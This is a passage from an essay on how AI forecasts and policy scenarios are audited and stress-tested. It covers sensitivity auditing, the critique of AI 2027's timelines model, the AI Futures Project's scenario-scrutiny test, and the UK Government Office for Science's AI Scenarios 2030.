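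Under the "garbage in, garbage out" rule, auditors look for inflated uncertainty as well as hidden uncertainty. That helps only when somebody knows roughly how wide a range should be, and nobody can say whether 1,200 years is a justified or excessive upper limit for Lifland's threshold. A better answer for policymakers is that uncertainty about a date is no reason to ignore it, since a range from 2025 to 2039 includes many years close enough to need preparation. Saltelli and colleagues present their rules as a minimum that can't rule out major blunders, and they don't claim that the rules will survive a political fight intact.

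Auditing may also be unfair to people who publish models. Mowshowitz argued that most other claims about the future of AI would fail the scrutiny that titotal gave *AI 2027*, and someone who offers only an opinion has no code to inspect. But most of the rules don't need code. An auditor could, for example, list the assumptions in *AI as Normal Technology* and ask why AI should spread as slowly as electricity did. Without a model, she couldn't measure how much the conclusion depends on each assumption, so some unfairness would remain. Readers could reduce it by treating the absence of a model as a gap in the evidence rather than a sign of caution.

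### Scenario scrutiny and the practice of 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) proposes a test for policy ideas that have no quantitative model. Under this test, anyone with a policy for advanced AI should try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, and treat failure as a serious warning. For example, someone who wants governments to retrain workers replaced by AI would have to say which jobs those workers move into and how soon AI could do those jobs too.

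The team found a gap in its plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. It then added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story, and changed its policy priorities to match.

Scenario scrutiny is a good way to find assumptions, but it doesn't vary them. A policy passes if it works in one plausible scenario, which its proposer usually chooses. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is a low bar, like requiring a builder to submit a blueprint with a bid. It also warns that writers can become too attached to one scenario, or more confident without becoming less confused. It recommends showing which parts of a story are uncertain with supplements, expandable boxes and footnotes like those of *AI 2027*, though most visitors to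 that website probably never opened them.

No official standard for auditing AI forecasts seems to have appeared by late 2026. The British government instead has a method for building scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, combines six major uncertainties into five possible futures that officials can use to test policies. Even if each uncertainty had only two settings, there would be 64 combinations, so five scenarios can't show how likely any outcome is. Officials can still use them to find policies that work in only one scenario, without having to trust a predicted date.

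The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, had independent experts comment on its AI scenarios in structured sessions while it was writing them. Reviewers like these can catch an implausible plot, but *AI 2027* was published with faults in its timelines model even after more than 100 people had given feedback on the scenario.
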